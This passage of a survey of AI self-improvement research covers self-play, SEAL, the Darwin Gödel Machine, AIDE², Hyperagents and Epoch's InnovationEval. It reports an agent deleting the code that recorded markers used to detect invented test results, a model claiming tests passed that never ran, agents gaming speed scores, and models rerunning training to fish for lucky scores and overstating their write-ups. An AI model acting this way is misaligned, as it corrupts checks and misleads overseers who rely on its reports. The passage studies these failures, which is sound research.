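The measure needs no answer key and, unlike the reward from votes, can help people decide when to stop training. Stopping once *C*ₜ had stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3% across the six methods, compared with 39.0% without the rule. The best possible stopping points would have added only 0.8 points more. With the full method, which also gives more weight to unfamiliar examples, continuing training on selected outside data raised the average maths score from 53.6% to 55.7%.

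*C*ₜ measures whether the new material is novel, not whether it is true or useful. A round of random characters would score highly because it would be very hard to predict. A high value is therefore not a good reason to continue, although a low one is a good reason to stop.

### Tasks without a right answer

Votes and interpreters are of little use for judging an essay or a piece of advice. Two systems from 2026 extend self-play to such tasks by comparing answers. In *G-Zero*, which shares some developers with R-Zero, a Challenger writes hints. The system uses these hints to form pairs of better and worse answers, then trains the Solver to prefer the better ones.

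Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, add a third model, a Judge that scores each answer between 0 and 1. The Solver learns to raise its scores, while the Challenger looks for tasks on which the Solver scores badly. If the Judge never changed, the Solver would stop learning once it could satisfy every preference the Judge had. Chu and colleagues therefore train the Judge too, on pairs of answers ranked by how the system produced them:

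1. The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering.
2. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

The Judge doesn't choose the winners in its own training data, so training can't simply reinforce its existing judgments. J-Zero beat the earlier methods by an average of 4.2 points on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on three without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods it was compared with, R-Zero and G-Zero, got worse after two.

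Both rankings are likely to be right on average, but not in every case. For example, splitting a short poem into subtasks could easily spoil it. If the assembled answers also tend to be longer, the Judge might learn to favour length.

J-Zero's Judge also starts as an existing model, Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. A model can't deduce what readers want from an essay by comparing its own drafts, because what readers want is a fact about people. Chu and colleagues describe their method as using zero data, but its knowledge of human preferences had to come from the models it started with.

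## Models that change how they are improved

The self-play systems let a model choose its problems, but people still decided how the results would change the model. More recent systems give the model part of that decision. Some let a model choose the material and settings for its own training. Others let an agent rewrite its *harness*, the code around a model that manages its prompts, tools, memory and search. In either case, better performance isn't evidence that the system has become better at making improvements.

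### SEAL: a model that writes its own training notes

Students often rewrite a textbook as notes because the notes are easier to learn from. With this comparison in mind, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write material for its own training. Their method, SEAL, has two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, here a list of things that follow from the passage. A program fine-tunes the model on this text, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
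2. In the outer loop, the program tries five self-edits for each passage and finds the one that led to the best answers. It then trains the model to write more self-edits like that one.

The reward therefore depends on what the model learned from its notes, not on how good they look. The table shows how many questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after learning from one passage at a time or from 200 passages together.

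| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

These scores measure how well the model stored facts. A second experiment, which comes closer to testing reasoning, used puzzles from ARC, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the model has to apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, a small Llama model chose how to make extra training examples, for instance by rotating the grids, and set its own learning rate and number of training passes. These choices led to a right answer in 20% of attempts before the outer loop and 72.5% after it. The test had only eight puzzles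 with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with suitable settings. With settings designed by people, the model solved all eight.

SEAL probably made the model better at improving itself, since it learned more from its later notes than from its earlier ones. But the same model writes the notes and learns from them, and the outer loop changed it in both roles, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from better notes. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate model could write the notes, but they didn't try it.

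When SEAL's model learned from one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The reward covers only the current passage, so the outer loop doesn't discourage forgetting. SEAL also needs a set of questions and answers for every passage, and it takes 30 to 45 seconds to test each self-edit because it has to fine-tune the model first.

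*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. SEAL lets the model choose only data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

### Self-Developing: inventing ways to merge models

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?*, let a model write part of the procedure itself. Their system, Self-Developing, works on *model merging*, which combines the parameters of several models without further training. If *M*₀ is the starting model and *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ are versions of a related model that other developers fine-tuned, the merged model is

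*M* = *M*₀ + *a*(*C*₁ − *M*₀, *C*₂ − *M*₀, *C*₃ − *M*₀)

where *a* is a rule for combining the differences. A standard human-designed rule, Task Arithmetic, multiplies each difference by a fixed number and adds the results. In Self-Developing, a copy of the starting model writes *a* as a Python function. In each of three rounds it writes 3,000 functions, of which usually 100 to 300 run. The system tests the merged models and trains the copy to prefer the functions that worked best over those that worked worst.

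One early merging function combined averages of the parameters with their maximum and minimum values. A later one also adjusted the mixture based on how far apart the models' parameters were. The best merged model scored 76.1% on GSM8K, compared with 70.1% for the starting model and 71.9% for Task Arithmetic. Ishibashi and colleagues report a 4.3-point advantage over human-designed methods. On MATH, the best invented function and Task Arithmetic both scored 8.5%.

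However, Task Arithmetic had 27 combinations of mixing ratios to choose from, while the model's functions gave the system hundreds of merged models. A broader search over human-designed rules might have closed some of the gap. The invented rules transferred well to three new models. Without changes, they reached 78.8% on GSM8K, compared with 71.4% for Task Arithmetic with ratios chosen for those models. The best of the three models already scored 75.5% by itself, so the gain over it was a smaller 3.3 points.

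Self-Developing comes close to a swap test because every round applies its functions to the same starting model. On GSM8K, the best results from the three rounds were 75.8%, 76.0% and 76.1%, a difference of about four questions out of 1,220. The MATH scores rose more clearly, from 7.0% to 7.5% and then 8.5%, and good functions became more common in later rounds. But the researchers also made the sampling less random each round, which could have reduced the number of bad functions even without training. So the results are at most suggestive evidence that the model got better at inventing functions.

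The experiment also doesn't test whether a model that reasons better is better at improving models. The merged model is better at maths, but it is never used to write merging functions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits its own code

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead. The system starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite the code around its language model, which never changes.

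In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads records of the agent's failures and suggests one new feature, which the agent adds to its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and puts it in the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The archive keeps weak agents in use because a poor version may lead to a good one later. The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

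*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where α is its score and *n* is the number of working agents already made from it. An agent that scores 50% and has nine such descendants gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. An untried agent that scores only 20% gets 0.047, almost the same. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, included two that scored worse than their own parents.

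The main results after 80 rounds show the effects of removing parts of the system. Polyglot is a set of tasks in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

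The system found improvements such as replacing part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. Its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, which contains many tasks it had not used for selection. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot. This is reassuring because o1 could see SWE-bench's private tests when it suggested features, so it might have suggested changes that helped only on those tests.

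The agent clearly became better at programming. The evidence that it also became better at improving itself is in the third row of the table. With a fixed improver, the agent gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Letting the improver change accounts for the other 11 points, though part of that difference may be luck. About half of the agents from the full system could still edit code, compared with a third of those from the fixed improver. However, Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared only whole runs and did not run a swap test.

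Some self-improving coding agents are designed on the assumption that a better programmer will be better at modifying its own program. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues report a mismatch between an agent's coding score and its potential for further self-improvement, so an agent that solves the current tasks well may be a poor starting point for later versions.

### When an agent removed the evidence

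In another experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the system to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and the test had passed, when it had run nothing. To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever it actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent received a score from 0 to 2 on three tasks.

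One agent actually reduced the model's invention of test results and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it had removed the code that recorded the markers used to detect invented results, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent test results, but the checking program could no longer detect them.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agent, and found that such cheating was more common when they left it visible. But the check relied on records produced by code the agent could edit. Keeping the scoring program out of reach isn't enough if the system controls the evidence that program uses.

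### AIDE²: one research agent rewriting another

AIDE², built by the company Weco, improves an agent that carries out AI research tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes its two nested searches. In the inner search, the research agent has a fixed amount of money to spend on improving a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, and sees a public score for each attempt. In the outer search, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system tests each new version on a range of tasks and keeps it if it beats the best previous version on data that the research agent never sees.

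Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by AIDE-human, a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress because, by the earlier calculation, a noisy test would accept about four of 99 useless changes on average. Two further runs accepted two and four, which brings the average over all three runs to 4.3. Results on tasks not used for selection are much more convincing. The final agent matched or beat AIDE-human on four outside benchmarks. One involved the numerical core of a weather-forecasting program, a kind of problem absent from the selection tasks. On that benchmark, both improved versions that Weco tested found nearly the same successful changes in all three runs, while AIDE-human and the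 starting agent each found a comparable solution at most once.

Much of the rewriting changed how the agent used its budget. The starting agent kept refining its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into many of its prompts. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious changes and complete rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It also summarises its history, which made its prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Another added rule, meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, never changed which solution the agent chose.

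The final agent also exploited weaknesses in its scoring less often. Weco tested this by having the agents speed up small programs for graphics processors. An agent counted as gaming the score if its program ran faster in the isolated test but the gain didn't carry over when the program was used to train a model. This happened in 55% of 38 cases for the starting agent and 32% for the final one, although the search had not selected for less gaming. The sample is small, and the researchers don't know which rewrites were responsible.

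Weco's team calls the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. The claim is weaker than it may appear, because the same human-designed agent, AIDE-human, made every rewrite in the eight-day run. AIDE-human ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a more expensive model than the Gemini 3 Flash used by the agent it rewrote.

In the separate swap test, the team had an improved agent run the outer loop. It reached roughly its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for AIDE-human, but this difference was as inconclusive as the final scores. The researchers don't claim that the process accelerates.

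### Hyperagents: rewriting the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not change the step that suggested what to improve. Adding another agent to improve that step would only create a new fixed step above it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by combining the agent that solves tasks and the agent that proposes changes into one program, which can edit all of its own code. The underlying language models stay fixed.

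The team ran this system on two tasks together: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. On new test cases, it scored 0.710 for paper review, compared with 0.0 when the original improver made every change, and 0.372 for robotics, compared with 0.213. The starting program scored 0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of that gain came from learning the right format.

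Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested the improvers on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. They froze each improver, gave it 50 attempts to produce better graders, and measured the gain in test accuracy. They transferred the task-solving agent and the improver separately to find out which one mattered.

| Task-solving agent at the start | Improver | Median gain over five runs | 95% confidence interval |
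|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| From the earlier tasks | Original | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Original | From the earlier tasks | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| From the earlier tasks | From the earlier tasks | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The first and third rows form a swap test. The later improver did far better, and nearly all the benefit came from the improver rather than from the agent it started with. Among these systems, this is the clearest evidence that an improver got better. During the earlier tasks, the improver had added code to track scores across versions and a memory for its conclusions. In one note, it wrote that a version of the paper reviewer was accurate but too harsh, and suggested combining that version's critical reasoning with the balance of another.

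There are reasons for some caution about the size of the gain. The original grader again scored 0 because of its answer format, and the original improver usually failed to fix the format in 50 attempts, so it was a weak baseline. The later improver may also have carried over some knowledge of how to grade, since judging papers and grading proofs are related skills. The equal budgets don't include the resources used to develop the later improver.

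The researchers let both programs keep editing their improvers for 200 rounds. The one that started with the earlier experience reached 0.640 and the one that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The better improver gave the system a head start but didn't clearly raise its final score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

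### What stayed out of reach

All five systems took over decisions that people usually make, but people still set the goal, the test of success and the budget.

| System | What it could change | What judged the changes | Limit on the search | Evidence of a better improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Its training material or settings | Questions or puzzles with known answers | Two rounds of 50 passages in the main experiment | Later notes taught more, but the learner had changed too |
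| Self-Developing | The rule for merging models | Scores on maths problems | Three rounds of 3,000 functions | Same starting model; small gains and a change in sampling |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Programming benchmarks | 80 rounds | Beat a fixed improver over whole runs; no swap test |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Hidden scores on research tasks | 99 rewrites, with a spending limit per task | Swap test, inconclusive |
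| Hyperagents | The code of both the agent and its improver | Scores on tasks chosen by people | 100 rounds in the main experiment | Swap test, clearly positive on one new task |

These systems have more functional autonomy than R1-Zero or the self-play models, because they control more of their learning. Nobody could have written the memory notes in Hyperagents beforehand, because the notes depend on what earlier versions got wrong. But the systems could not replace an uninformative benchmark or extend their time budget.

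### Whether the evaluator should stay fixed

The main argument for a fixed evaluator is that a system can otherwise raise its score by weakening the test. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* compares the evaluator to a ruler and argues that current systems can search for improvements because they don't control the evaluator. The deleted markers show what can happen when systems control even part of it. A fixed test also makes versions comparable, since a rise from 40 to 50 means little if the test changed in between. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the evaluation in Hyperagents fixed for stability and safety, but acknowledged that this limits how far the system can modify itself.

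AIDE² is a more favourable example of a system changing its evaluation. The scoring program for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent added a patch that let the other cases run. The repair was useful, but a system that can make it might also be able to make a harmful change, so someone outside the loop still has to check which kind of change it has made.

The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that an agent's improvement slows or stops once it has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. If two agents both score 100%, the test can't show which is better. The paper's solution is to let the evaluators evolve along with the agents. Another objection to fixed evaluators is that they limit autonomy. A system that can't revise its measure of success is still pursuing a goal that someone else has defined, however freely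 it chooses its methods.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because an evaluator can change without coming under the control of the system it judges. Schmid describes a process in which later versions of an agent face harder tests that remain independent of it, though he considers the public evidence for this process thin. Harder tests would deal with the ceiling, but the objection about autonomy would remain if people wrote them. If the system wrote them, it would have to judge its own work, and Der Spiegel (2026) points out that an open-ended loop may stop after its first round if an AI system can't tell whether its work is good.

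## Models asked to invent a training method

SEAL let a model choose the material and settings for its own training, but people designed the training algorithm, as they did for R1-Zero and the self-play systems. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether frontier models can invent a better training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) calls the results "underwhelming".

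### Rediscovering a method the models had not seen

The models had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers published in January 2026. Ordinary RLVR scores a crashed program 0 and ignores the error message. SDPO turns such messages into a training signal for individual tokens, without a separate teacher model. The model rereads its failed attempt together with the message, and training moves its original predictions towards the ones it makes after seeing the message. GEPA uses similar feedback to rewrite a prompt instead of changing the model's parameters.

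Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. It asked them for a new technique, to be applied after pretraining, that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop. The result can be expressed as a share of the human method's gain:

(agent's method − baseline) / (SDPO − baseline)

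If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, a method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower, and some of its gain came from outside the task's scope. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the gain within scope, Sol achieved 15%, apparently by copying methods it already knew. Owen's full report (2026), also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, puts Fable 5 at 2%, while the summary says Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance.

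Both models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. Owen and Bye don't know how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, a person would have to check all of the work, which uses up some of the time that automation is supposed to save.

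SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success that many human researchers with the same budget would presumably fail to match. Fable 5's score may also understate what Anthropic's models can do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

### Models that already knew the method

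Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out before it finished its write-up. Their training data was more recent and probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score in the test with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO as its source, but it had searched the starting code for that name while working.

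A high score is weak evidence of invention if the model has memorised the answer, as with a contaminated benchmark. The newer models' failures are more informative. Neither model matched the original SDPO result, and Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper, so part of the difficulty is getting a known idea to work.

Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. An agent that had thought of SDPO independently might have discarded it in the same way. We therefore can't tell from Sol's 15% whether the model lacked good ideas or failed to develop one.

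### Research graded by people who had answered the same question

InnovationEval still gave the agents a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without one, using questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it usually handles.

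Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model, a separate GPU budget, and web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its two papers as they would conference submissions. They gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

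The agents did badly once those hypotheses ran into problems. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based mostly on small tests, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The reviewer's apparent accuracy could reflect a generation-verification gap that the agents failed to use. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked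 equally accurate.

The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. Sol used its whole budget in just over two days and again made no original contribution, so the failures don't seem specific to one model or one agent program.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report failure, which may have encouraged the negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These factors might have lowered a grade, but they don't explain why the agents abandoned their best ideas so early.

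Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents didn't inflate their final results, and they dropped attractive claims that failed their tests. One possible reason is that they had no numerical score to raise by repeating runs.

### Carrying out a procedure and devising one

Once someone has set the goal and the scoring method, carrying out an improvement procedure means proposing changes, testing them and keeping the ones that help. Devising a procedure starts with noticing what is wrong with the current one, such as the fact that RLVR doesn't use error messages. The researcher then has to choose an experiment to test an alternative and decide how many bad results would be enough to reject it. An agent could use its whole budget adjusting GRPO's settings without taking any of these steps.

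In one pilot experiment, Kirgis and colleagues gave Fable 5 the logs of earlier runs and asked it to improve the agents' harness. The model made broad changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to fix the main problems. AIDE² did improve a harness, but it had a search procedure that tested each of its 99 rewrites.

Feedback on a training method is also slow and noisy, whereas an agent that speeds up a program can often measure the result within minutes. If one training run took 100 GPU-hours, Epoch's budget would allow 30 runs, and an agent that tested each idea three times to average out the noise could try only ten ideas. It would have to choose them well, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents were weakest at this kind of judgment.

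Researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas. AI research also requires many other abilities. Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research lists more than sixty tasks and rates the automation of each separately.

Success on InnovationEval would be strong evidence for the better-improver claim, because a training method is an improver, and comparing two methods with the same starting model and training time amounts to a swap test.

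### What the laboratories measure

Most of the laboratories' own figures come from work where people had already set the goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives several, and The Decoder reports a score from OpenAI. The table also includes *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a randomised pilot by METR, an independent evaluator.

| Organisation | Result | What it measures |
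|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | The amount of code, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Anthropic | Research staff said a model let them produce about 4 times as much | The median of 130 people's own estimates |
| Anthropic | Claude made a training program 52 times faster, up from 3 times a year earlier | Speed on a fixed task; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times |
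| Anthropic | Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time | Claude's own ratings of 129 moments, all chosen because the researcher had taken a detour |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points more than GPT-5.5 | Performance on OpenAI's internal self-improvement benchmark |
| METR | People with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight | Human working time spent speeding up a fine-tuning program |

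OpenAI's score compares two models on tasks that the company chose, so it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI develops new models. OpenAI also announced that Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and said this help saved its researchers several weeks. That is substantial engineering work, but it doesn't require a new training method. OpenAI judges in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that Sol doesn't reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR also concluded that Sol doesn't enable fully automated AI research, according to R&D World. OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's evaluation (2026) before publication.

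Anthropic's strongest evidence of invention comes from a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured progress as the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment.

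In this project, the agents seem to have done more than carry out a procedure. Like InnovationEval, it asked them for a better way to train a model and gave them a score to raise. But Anthropic compared its agents with a week of human work, while Epoch used a published success as the standard. Anthropic also says that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the agents may have found methods that mainly suited the test.

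Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. Both statements could be true if recursive self-improvement includes any help that AI gives in building its successors, because such help could contribute to every new model without making the index rise faster.

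Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research considerably even if people keep choosing its direction, because most progress is incremental. A simple formula shows how far this argument goes. If people do a share *h* of the work at their usual speed and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

With *s* = 8, research goes 5.9 times faster if people do 5% of the work, but only 2.6 times faster if they do 30%. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the speed-up would be at most 20 times with a 5% human share and 3.3 times with 30%. Anthropic's view that progress would keep compounding therefore depends on the human share continuing to shrink or on people getting faster at their part. The formula leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments to run.

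### What frontier models add to the evidence

Most of the experiments on reinforcement learning and self-play used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the limits they found could be due to the models' size. Sol, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are far more capable, and they had thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They could run a research project for days but still made poor decisions about which ideas to pursue and when to abandon them, so greater general ability had not been enough to solve this problem by the summer of 2026.

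Small open models are better for finding out why a method works. Researchers can train them repeatedly, compare them with their base models and change their activations. Outsiders can't do this with Sol or Fable 5, so they have to infer the causes of a failure from what the agent wrote and did.

Results for frontier models also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and are getting better at work that is hard to score. Tests of invention stop working once models have trained on the paper that contains the answer. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of new models within months of its publication, so Epoch will need to use a different training method to test whether those models can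 invent one.
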